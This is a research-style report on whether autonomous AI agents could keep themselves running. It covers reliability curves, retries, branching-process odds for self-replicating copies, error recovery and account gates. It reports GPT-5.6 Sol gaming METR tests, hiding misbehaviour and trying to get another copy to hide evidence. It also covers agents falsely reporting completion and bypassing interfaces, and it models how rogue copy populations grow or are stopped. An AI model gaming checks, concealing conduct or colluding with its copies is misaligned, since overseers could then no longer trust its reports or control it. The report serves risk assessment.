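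METR's researchers replied that their method already covers the spread in difficulty, because they fit the curve to every task at each length. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR's figures applied to tasks of average difficulty, but he still doubted that they captured the full spread. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that handled estimated task times separately, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The estimated times probably account for part of the disagreement. The statistician recalled that, among tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

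The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is therefore a poor measure of how careless an agent is. For an agent living on its own, the horizon at 99% or higher would matter more, because server rent is due every month and one bad month can be enough to lose the server. METR says it can't estimate such horizons with its current data. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

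### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

Within a year, Ord no longer preferred a constant hazard as his explanation. Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use for failures whose risk changes over time. Under this distribution, the chance of success is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, as it does for newborn animals that survive their first weeks, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for car parts that wear out.

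Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

The revision makes a large difference for tasks much longer or shorter than the agent's 50% horizon. With the constant hazard of Ord's first model, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours completes a 20-hour task 6% of the time and a half-hour task 93% of the time. With k at 0.6, the figures are 20% and 84%. The Weibull curve also gives a more realistic gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon is 3.5 times shorter when k is 0.9 and 6.6 times shorter when k is 0.6.

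Hamilton's Weibull curve did not fit the data clearly better than METR's curve, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 language models. But the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. Ord concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

If hazards do decline, a copy of a self-sustaining agent that survives its first few weeks would have a better chance of surviving the next few, and the survivors could become a lasting problem. But a falling hazard curve doesn't prove that any one agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, for a reason Ord had already noted in a 2025 footnote.

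Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on each task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. In the first hour, 28% of runs fail. In the eleventh hour, only about 7% of the remaining runs fail, because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have already failed. The overall hazard falls even though the hazard on each task stays the same.

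Zhao (2026) generalized this observation in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November 2026. If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, any Weibull curve with shape k could have come from agents whose hazard within each task has shape k or any larger shape, including shapes above 1. A measured k of 0.6 is thus compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, and more precise data of the same kind would not show which.

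Zhao's solution uses repeated runs of the same task. It measures how often an agent succeeds in both of two attempts at tasks of a given length, then finds the longer length at which the agent succeeds that often in a single attempt. If the hazard on each task is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, however hard the task is, so the longer length is double the shorter. If the hazard rises as the agent works, the second hour of a long run is riskier than the first, so the longer length is less than double the shorter, and if the hazard falls, the longer length is more than double.

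Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no convincing sign of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, runs launched in separate batches pointed to a rising hazard. The evidence from METR's newer suite was weaker. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way still showed signs of a rising hazard, but none of the ten strong models did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks that people had actually timed.

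These results depend on assumptions that the data can't check:

- Runs of the same task are independent of each other, apart from the difficulty they share.
- Longer tasks are no more or less varied in difficulty, relative to their length, than shorter ones.
- The success curve has the shape METR assumes.
- METR's choice of which tasks to run more often has not distorted the sample.
- A four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that goes on for another two hours.

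If the last assumption is false, an apparently rising hazard may only mean that difficulty for AI systems grows faster than the time people need. If the first assumption is false because runs share a glitch, the test is biased towards finding a rising hazard. Zhao used runs from separate batches to reduce that risk, but this would not remove the bias from a cause shared by all the batches. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, with the author checking the results, so an independent replication would be valuable.

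Zhao's argument that single-run curves can't settle the question is stronger than the finding about rising hazards, because it depends on far fewer assumptions. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths and planting errors along the way. Until someone does this on a large scale, it is unsafe to assume that a copy that has survived one month is likely to survive the next.

### When retries win

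The calculations so far cover a single attempt. If the agent can try again, a low success rate may be enough. With a 20% chance of success on each try, ten independent tries produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The same formula made RepliBench's pass@10 scores a generous measure of reliability, but an agent that can retry really does have this advantage.

The ability to retry is the best reply to the claim that poor everyday reliability will hold agents back. A person who filled in a form wrongly four times in five would be hopeless at office work, but the same failure rate is a minor nuisance for a program that can try again within a minute at almost no cost.

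Retries help more when the agent has less work to repeat. In the 500-step task with a 1% error rate on each step, an agent that starts over after every failure needs about 105 attempts to have an even chance of finishing. If it instead saves its work every 50 steps and repeats only the stretch that went wrong, it completes a stretch about 60% of the time on each try. With up to five tries at each of the ten stretches, it finishes the task 91% of the time.

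But the 91% figure assumes that the agent always knows when a stretch has gone wrong. If it notices only half its failures and carries on from a faulty result after the others, its chance of finishing falls to 6%. Being able to retry makes the everyday skill of noticing mistakes more valuable, because an agent that believes it has succeeded won't try again.

### A population does not need every copy to succeed

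Retries can also happen across copies, because a population can grow as long as the average copy leaves more than one successor before it fails. A copy whose attempts to set up a successor fail four times in five still leaves about 1.5 successors on average if it can make seven or eight attempts.

An average above one successor per copy doesn't guarantee growth, because the first few copies may by chance leave few or no successors. Mathematicians treat this as a branching process, a model also used for family names and infectious diseases. Let q be the probability that all the descendants of one copy eventually die out. If the copy leaves three successors, all three lines must die out, which has probability q³ if their fates are independent. Multiplying the matching probability for each possible number of successors by how likely that number is, then adding the results, gives an equation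 for q.

If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, which describes the count of events that happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance q that a copy's line dies out satisfies q = exp(−R(1 − q)), where R is the average number of successors per copy. For R = 1.5, q is about 0.42, so a single copy's line has a 42% chance of dying out and a 58% chance of continuing to grow. Just over half of that 42% comes from the first copy leaving no successor, which happens 22% of the time.

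| Average successors per copy | Chance of dying out, starting from 1 copy | Starting from 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 20% | Practically zero |

A population of copies can keep growing only if each copy produces more than one successor on average, which can happen even if most individual attempts fail. At an average of 1.5, launching ten copies would almost remove the role of luck, but at 0.9 no number of launches would produce lasting growth. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, has built a simulator of how copies might spread, but the threshold follows from this simple model.

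The Poisson assumption is favourable to the copies because it understates how much their numbers of successors could vary. Suppose that each copy sets up successors at a steady rate until a fatal mistake ends it, and that its hazard is constant, as in Ord's first model. Many copies then die almost at once while a few last a long time. For the same average number of successors, this unevenness makes the population more likely to die out early. The chance of dying out becomes 1/R, or 67% at an average of 1.5 successors. A falling hazard would spread lifetimes out further and raise this chance.

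### When failures repeat

The formula for ten tries assumes that the attempts are independent, and for AI agents they often aren't. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's sets of repeated runs, in which the same AI system attempts the same task several times. In 83% of the sets, the runs all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that a METR-style curve assigns to tasks of each length.

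Part of the excess arises because some tasks are much easier or harder than their length suggests, so the runs need not have influenced one another. The cause makes little difference to an agent trying to get past one particular obstacle, since every retry is at the same task. Suppose an agent's 20% success rate is an average over two kinds of task, half on which it succeeds 40% of the time and half on which it never does. Ten tries at a task then give it a 50% chance of success, rather than the 89% it would have if each try had an independent 20% chance. If it always succeeds on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, ten tries are no better than one.

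The same pattern appears when developers let AI systems attempt a test question many times and use a checker to pick out a correct answer. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that explains why the gains from extra attempts come more slowly than expected if the attempts were independent. If all the questions were equally hard, the share left unsolved would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. Because some questions are far harder than others, the last ones take a disproportionate number of attempts to solve.

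Copies that run the same model with the same scaffold share the same weaknesses, so a thousand of them may all get stuck at the same point. The identity check in RepliBench, which the tested models failed completely, is an obstacle of this kind. If a model has no chance of passing the check, more attempts won't help. The copies would do better if they tried different routes, but they would first have to recognise that the current one had failed.

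Consistent results can also help the agent, though, because successes repeat too. Suppose an agent must make the same payment every month for a year and gets it right 90% of the time. If each month's result is independent, it makes all twelve payments only 28% of the time. If instead it always gets some kinds of payment right and always gets the others wrong, it has a 90% chance of making all twelve, because they are all the same kind.

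METR's data suggest that agents are somewhere in between. Zhao cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been four times shorter if the runs were independent and the hazard were constant and the same on every task. Repeating a job therefore reduces an agent's overall reliability less than doing a new one. This helps an agent pay a familiar bill, but not when it can't work out how to pay in the first place.

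### When a mistake is expensive or final

Even a small share of fatal failures limits what retries can do. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, a 70% chance of failing harmlessly, and a 10% chance of failing in a way that prevents further attempts. The agent then has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, and no number of attempts can raise that above 67%, because a fatal failure may come before a success. If fatal failures are as likely as successes, the chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many times the agent tries.

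An agent can therefore be careless about some things, as long as it recognizes which actions it can't undo, such as sending its savings to another address, and is reliable about those.

Retries also cost money, so making ten attempts at a 20% success rate is much more practical for filling in a form than for renting expensive hardware. The hypothetical copy from the discussion of survival earned $300 a month after its own computing costs and spent $600 to set up a successor. If it pays the $600 whether or not the attempt works, and only one attempt in five does, each successor costs $3,000 on average. The copy then has to last ten months to replace itself instead of two.

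### When someone is watching

Every failed attempt can also attract attention. A company that sees ten failed sign-ups from the same place can block the eleventh, and a bank can freeze an account after several odd transfers. The chance of success then falls with each try, so the ten-tries formula overstates the agent's overall chance of success.

Defenders can stop a population of copies from growing without catching every one, as long as they push the average number of successors per copy below one. If each copy would otherwise leave 1.5 successors, they need to stop just over a third of them, and if it would leave three, just over two thirds. Copies of one system tend to fail in the same way, so defenders who find one weakness may be able to use it against all of them. For example, a single fix to a sign-up page would block every copy that relied on it. An agent with high margins and a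 new trick could still grow quickly before defenders find the trick, and this arithmetic can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

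## Noticing mistakes and recovering from them

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to detect that something has gone wrong, find the cause, choose another approach, and check that the new approach worked. It can fail at any of these steps. Calculations of reliability on long tasks combine them into a single number, the share of mistakes that the agent fixes before they do damage.

A language model attempts all four steps by reading the scaffold's record of the run and writing the next action, with no separate mechanism for detecting problems. Suppose an agent is copying its notes to a second server when the disk there fills up. The agent can respond only if the record includes some text about the full disk, or if the model writes a command that would reveal the problem.

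| Step | What the agent depends on | How it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | An error message, or a result that looks wrong | A tool returns a plausible but wrong result |
| Finding the cause | A record of earlier steps | The step that caused the trouble has dropped out of the record |
| Choosing another route | An alternative to try, and files still in usable condition | The agent repeats itself or damages its own files |
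| Checking the new route | A way to test the result | The agent reports success without testing |

### Detecting a failure

Agents are much better at spotting failures that come with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six language models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, share trading and file management, for a total of 1,920 trials. In four out of five trials, Kraishan made one tool fail once. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a setting as if it had been renamed, or returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number 20% to 60% off.

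The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials where the tool gave an error message, but in only 58.8% of those where it gave a plausible wrong value. Some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms, since the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool had worked properly. An agent can recognise an error message without knowing what the right answer would be, but to catch a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, for example by noticing that a car's reported fuel level is higher than its tank can hold.

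This difference could have a large effect in the earlier example of a 500-step job, where an agent saves its work every 50 steps and can retry each stretch up to five times. An agent that notices 91% of its failed stretches finishes the job 54% of the time, compared with 9% for an agent that notices 59%. The comparison is rough because Kraishan planted faults in tools, while the example concerns an agent's own mistakes. The models Kraishan tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also weaker than the best models of 2026.

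An agent's mistakes often produce no error message, because a computer will carry out a wrong instruction just as it would a right one. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop computers and, for each run, located the mistake that the agent never undid. The mistake took a median of 17 steps to become evident. In 60% of the runs where it became evident, it did so only at the final step.

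In one run, a user asked for his usual order from the salad chain Sweetgreen. The agent, running Kimi-K3, failed to open his order history at step 3 but carried on, and at step 43 it reported that it had finished. Most people would have noticed that the page hadn't opened. Planning errors and misperceptions, such as picking records from the wrong year, made up 57% of the decisive mistakes in the collection. Only 19% were slips in carrying out an action, and the rest were errors in deciding when to stop.

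Hu and colleagues then put each agent back into its own failed runs, at points up to 25 steps after the mistake, and let it continue without warning it about the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of explicitly recognising the problem, 44.0% when it resumed five steps after the mistake, but it completed none of the tasks from that point in any of three attempts. GPT-5.5 had the highest completion rate, finishing 25.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when it resumed 20 steps after the mistake.

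When GPT-5.5 started simpler tasks from a clean state, it completed 85.0% of them at least once in three attempts. That figure isn't directly comparable with the recovery results, because the recovery tasks chained several of the simpler ones together and Hu and colleagues selected runs that each agent had already failed. The experiment measures how agents do after missing a mistake, not how often they catch one straight away.

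### Finding the cause

Once an agent has noticed a failure, a specific error message can make the cause much easier to diagnose. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, includes 96 runs in which three coding agents turned visual designs into working web pages. An automated analysis found 590 errors in these runs, and the agents corrected 70.3% of them themselves. They recovered from more than 85% of the errors where a programming tool described the problem in a structured form, but from only 17% of those that showed up as ambiguous configuration problems.

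Oddly, this difference favours expert work. Programmers built their tools to give precise error messages, so an agent may find it easier to repair a broken program than to work out why nobody has answered its email. An agent living on its own would often do both.

Without an informative message, the agent has to trace the mistake through its own record, which may no longer go back far enough. The agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the one that showed a mistake dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps later. Over that interval, GPT-5.5 recognised problems more often (from 16.2% to 21.0%) but completed fewer tasks (from 25.5% to 18.9%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences of a mistake become easier to see as they spread, while its origin becomes harder to trace. Better notes might help, since a scaffold can keep a written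 log of decisions long after it has dropped the screenshots.

Noticing a problem also helped less than one might expect. Averaged across the six agents, runs in which the agent recognised the problem succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the other runs. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected files unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. In some of the successful runs counted as lacking recognition, the agent may have noticed the problem without mentioning it, since the measure counts only problems that the agent mentions.

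### Choosing another route

Repeating an action that had just failed used to be one of the most common ways agents got stuck, as in the 2023 pilot. To see what had changed, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released about a year later, and assigned each failure one main cause.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
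|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 12 runs to 2 is good evidence that the newer agent adapted better, but the scaffold may explain part of the drop. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, while the scaffold for o1 made the model propose six possible actions, three of which ignored its current plan, and then rate them. A scaffold like this pushes any model to consider alternatives. The comparison also covers only failed runs, and o1's failures came on harder tasks because it had solved the easier ones.

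Exact repetition was rare in Kraishan's trials too. Depending on the fault, between 12.5% and 22.2% of the affected trials included at least three consecutive calls to one tool, but fewer than 2% included three identical calls. When the tool had disappeared for good, this persistence was little use, and the agents reached the same result as in a normal run only 39.9% of the time. Two normal runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time, because agents don't always do a task the same way. The other three faults lowered the match rate by only three or four points, which is within the ordinary variation between runs.

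Noticing that a different action is needed and choosing one are separate skills. Kraishan compared reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before acting, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to change their next action after a fault but 9.3 points less likely to notice the fault, and they recovered no more often than the ordinary models.

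A new route can also fail because the agent has damaged files or data it needs. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new code in the wrong part of a file. Its attempts to fix this with a text-editing command introduced faulty indentation and duplicate sections, so it eventually rewrote the whole file. This worked because the agent could still reconstruct what the file should contain, which it couldn't do if it had garbled its only list of passwords.

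Some mistakes cannot be repaired, and a fair test has to separate them from mistakes the agent merely failed to repair. *SecondChance* (2026), another benchmark for recovery, labels each error as repairable, impossible to repair, or unknown. It restores every agent to the same point after a real mistake, then separately scores whether the agent corrected the mistake, left everything else intact, disclosed what had happened, and completed the task. Disclosure matters to a user because the user can step in. An agent on its own has nobody to tell, but it still needs an honest record of the mistake for its own later use.

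### Checking that the new route worked

The newer agent, o1, was better at getting past obstacles, but 16 of its 32 failed runs ended because it abandoned the task early. Kwa and colleagues used this label when an agent submitted a nonsensical answer partway through or submitted a solution without checking it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, also separates stopping too early from failing to stop and from looping, because each has a different remedy.

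Agents can check their work most easily when the task comes with a test. Kwa and colleagues found that every model they tried had trouble without clear feedback or an easy way to verify an answer. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved working out a hidden mathematical function when each probe was costly. Agents also tended not to look for information until something went wrong. In one task, the instructions mentioned a document that explained how to use a piece of software, but agents guessed first and opened the document only after an error. The 2023 agent that guessed where its own program was stored also didn't look first, but it got no error that would have prompted it to check.

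METR tried the agents on some of its staff's routine work, and the agents did much worse than the staff. One job was to add simple comments to ten program files. Someone who knew the project did it in less than five minutes, but three models, including o1, failed in all of about 30 attempts. An outside programmer took about an hour and a half, so the job wasn't an everyday task for a newcomer. The agents failed partly because they didn't know the project, but an agent that kept good notes could build up that knowledge.

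Kwa and colleagues also scored their test tasks for messiness, using 16 features such as limited resources and changing surroundings. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. This counts against the idea that progress in messy settings has stalled, although even the messier tasks were tidy compared with ordinary life.

### Which mistakes end a run

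The comparison of GPT-4 and o1 gives each run a single label but doesn't identify where the trouble began. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 170 failed runs step by step. They marked the first failure in each run that the agent never recovered from, and sorted these failures into nine categories by cause. Each run took a person 20 minutes or more.

Across all runs, agents misread a tool's output in about 31% and departed from their instructions or plan in about 24%. An incorrectly written command was the decisive failure in only one of the 170 runs. The agents knew how to operate their tools, but were worse at understanding the results and sticking to the job. In one run, an agent got past its first obstacle by switching from a web browser to a file-reading tool, then failed for good by making up a file's location.

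This pattern seems to favour the view that everyday skills are the bottleneck, but the label "misread the output" covers very different things. It could mean miscounting a shop's T-shirts in the customer-service runs, while in the runs about faults in cloud services it meant misinterpreting technical diagnostics that most office workers couldn't interpret either. Some of the agents were also old by 2026. The customer-service runs, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

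### Teaching agents to recover

In two studies, instructing agents to check for errors or advising them on recovery helped little or not at all. Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check briefly after each tool call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed no more faults than before. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, planted errors in agents' tools and tested recovery advice in a working installation of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. Compared with a neutral reminder, the advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in the three main comparisons.

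More specific guidance worked better. In a follow-up study on six new tasks, agents with a revised recovery policy reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. In Gupta's tests of the revised policy, the gain came from a weak model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude already completed the cases where recovery was possible. The tasks supplied the exact text the agents had to enter, so they tested whether agents could carry out a known procedure despite interruptions, which is the easiest form of the problem.

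Training on recoveries has produced the largest gains so far. Hu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on 8,577 examples in which an agent made a real mistake, missed it for a while, and then repaired it. The share of inherited mistakes that the model recognised rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. An equal amount of training on runs without mistakes raised it only to 23.6%, so the improvement came mainly from practising recovery. The trained model still completed no tasks when it took over a run 20 or more steps after its original version had made a mistake. But the method is ordinary and cheap by large developers' standards, so this weakness may not last long.

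### Does reliability follow capability?

Error recovery is one part of a broader question, whether agents become more dependable as they become more capable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this doesn't happen automatically. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, meaning that repeated runs of a task turn out the same way;
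- robustness, meaning that the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, meaning that it rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it does.

The group split these into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model tried every task five times. It was also tested with five rewordings of each task, altered data formats, and tools that had a 20% chance of failing.

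Across 24 months of model releases, an overall score averaging the first three dimensions rose only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were better on average at judging their chances of success and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

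The formula for consistency makes this gap between reliability and capability less surprising. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improves from succeeding one time in ten to nine times in ten keeps the same score, 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from success. But an agent that has to keep itself running needs to succeed, and by that measure the improved agent is far more reliable.

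The finding by Rabanser and colleagues still shows that many agents can do a task, but not reliably. Repeated runs in METR's records look more consistent, perhaps because its tasks vary so widely in length that more of them are clearly within or clearly beyond an agent's ability. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and that their choice of metrics is subjective.

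### How often people still step in

Unlike agents in tests like these, agents at work usually have someone nearby. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success rates on tasks of several lengths generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

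An agent working alone might still have completed some of those tasks. A researcher might intervene to rescue a run or to add a preference missing from the request, and the figure doesn't separate the two. It also covers only successes, so it leaves out runs that failed despite help. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain ones. A record of why people stepped in would be more useful, because it would show whether they were mostly noticing mistakes, explaining them, suggesting alternatives or checking results.

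For comparison, METR's time horizons for the strongest models were already well above eight hours. But METR's test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher's request may contain gaps that only the researcher can fill. An agent working for its own survival would have no researcher to ask, but it also wouldn't have to guess what someone else wanted.

### Persistence that pursues the score

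An agent can notice an obstacle, find a way round it and confirm that the new route worked without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer.

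| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how METR scores the runs in which Sol cheated, and METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Counting those runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have done the work honestly, counting them as successes assumes that it could, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the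 long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

This kind of cheating takes much of the same persistence as recovering from mistakes. To find a hidden test suite, an agent has to probe an unfamiliar system, notice what doesn't work and try something else. It goes wrong at the last step, when it checks its work against the scorer instead of the task. A low score under METR's standard rule is therefore weak evidence that a model gives up easily, and a high score with cheating included is weak evidence that it can do the work. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed measure of ability.

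For an agent supporting itself, the damage from gaming a check depends on the job. If the goal is money, exploiting loopholes would help whenever it brings in money. In routine upkeep, though, an agent that edits its backup check to make it pass may have no working backup when it needs one. A programmer can only partly prevent this by building checks into the scaffold, because an agent that can change its own scaffold can also change the checks.

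It also makes reports of completion harder to interpret. The Sweetgreen agent may have made its false report because it simply missed a mistake. But METR observed that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such incidents, since this suggests that it would catch worse ones too. If nobody monitored a group of copies, each would have to rely on the others' reports about which servers were running and which bills were paid.

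## Accounts, identity checks and payments

An agent that rents a server needs an account with the hosting company and another account to pay from. A person can open both in a few minutes, but keeping them open takes some attention for as long as the agent runs, because invoices, security warnings and requests for information keep arriving.

### What holding an account involves

A customer signs up by giving a name, contact details and a way to pay. The company usually sends a code to an email address or phone number, so opening one account often depends on already having another. The customer then chooses a password, perhaps adds a second proof such as a code from an app, and has to store both somewhere that will still be accessible in six months.

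After that the work is irregular. Cards expire and prices change. Customers can ignore most of the company's notices, but occasionally one has a deadline. The company may ask the customer to log in again on a new machine, or suspend the account over a late payment or unusual use. To restore it, the customer has to work out the reason, collect evidence and appeal in time.

Most office workers find none of this hard, but an agent loses its password if the scaffold drops the part of the record that contains it and the agent hasn't saved it elsewhere.

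Small lapses also add up over a year. Suppose two notices a month need a correct response, and the agent mishandles one in twenty. If each mishandled notice closes the account, the account has a 29% chance of lasting a year (0.95^24). If the agent gets half of these closures reversed on appeal, the chance rises to 54%.

### Missing skill and deliberate gates

Agents fail at these chores for two reasons. Sometimes they lack a skill, as when they misread a page or lose a password. Other times they meet a gate, an obstacle that a company or a law imposes to keep out software or people who won't identify themselves.

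| Chore | Failure through missing skill | Gate that may stop a competent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up | Puts details in the wrong fields | CAPTCHA or identity check |
| Confirming contact details | Lets the code expire | Requirement for a phone number in a real person's name |
| Logging in again | Has lost the password | Extra check on an unusual login |
| Paying | Forgets the due date | Bank holds the payment for review |
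| Answering notices | Mistakes a warning for advertising | Request for new identity documents |
| Appealing a suspension | Ignores the reason given | Proof of identity before any review |

The phishing agent in the 2023 pilot ran into a security check at one hosting company and repeatedly misclicked at the next.

A CAPTCHA relies on software being worse than people at some puzzle, so it weakens as models improve unless companies change the puzzles or look at other signs. An identity check relies on a fact about the customer, and a more capable agent still has no passport. Without deception, the agent can pass only if a real person provides their own identity.

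### Computer use with the gates removed

Computer-use benchmarks measure only the skill part of the problem. The agent works on a real desktop inside a virtual machine, and testers score the files, forms and records it leaves behind.

Agents score close to the maximum on short tasks. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark took a person about two minutes. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the benchmark, listed the best system at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, working only from the screen, at 86.0%.

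Longer tasks are much harder. XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The group built and hosted 31 websites for it, including email, banking and team chat. Live websites would have blocked some agents as bots, so hosting the sites meant the scores measured only skill.

One task, filing an expense claim, closely resembles looking after an account. The agent has to follow a guide, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges and look up employee details in an older report. A new email may change the task while the agent is working, and the agent should ask the user about any inconsistency before submitting the claim.

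The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 20% to 24% of the time. No model the group plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

The group concluded that the agents could click and write code well enough, but lost track of what they were doing. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old one. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them. An agent that behaved like this as a customer could easily miss a change of terms or have an appeal rejected.

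The agents fail at some tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. In one booking task, a promotional pop-up drifted across the screen. The agent saw the close button in its latest screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. The 44.4% figure somewhat overstates the weakness of the best agents, because it is based on an average over five models, including weak ones.

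The overall score also reflects more than everyday skill, since research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the tasks, and some tasks involve engineering drawings or video editing. But the group's account of the failures supports the weak version of the claim. Agents that could operate the software still failed because they missed a message or didn't check their work.

Some agents also did things that could lead to losing an account. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for instance by pulling information directly from a web page's internal data. One agent uploaded a project with a secret access key still in it. An agent that leaks its own key lets strangers use its account, and one that bypasses the normal interface may look like an intruder to the company that runs the service.

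### Why 72.6% isn't comparable with 20.6%

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and said the model could do chores such as filling in online forms. This is a partial score, so it can be compared with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, but not with the 20.6% from three months earlier.

Each task has an average of 27 scoring checkpoints. Under the definitions in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on a scaffold tested with the same benchmark, full completion counts only tasks with a perfect score, while the partial score averages the credit earned on every task. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 74% and a full-completion score of zero. Full completion is usually the more relevant measure for tasks involving accounts, because a claim with the right receipts but the wrong account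 code doesn't get paid.

The test conditions differed too. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, OpenAI used a subset of a later release that runs offline, with simulated delays, and reported the best result at any effort setting. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% under OpenAI's conditions, so the fairest measure of Astra's gain is about seven points. Astra was also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with 75.

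| System | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original release, tested by the benchmark's designers |
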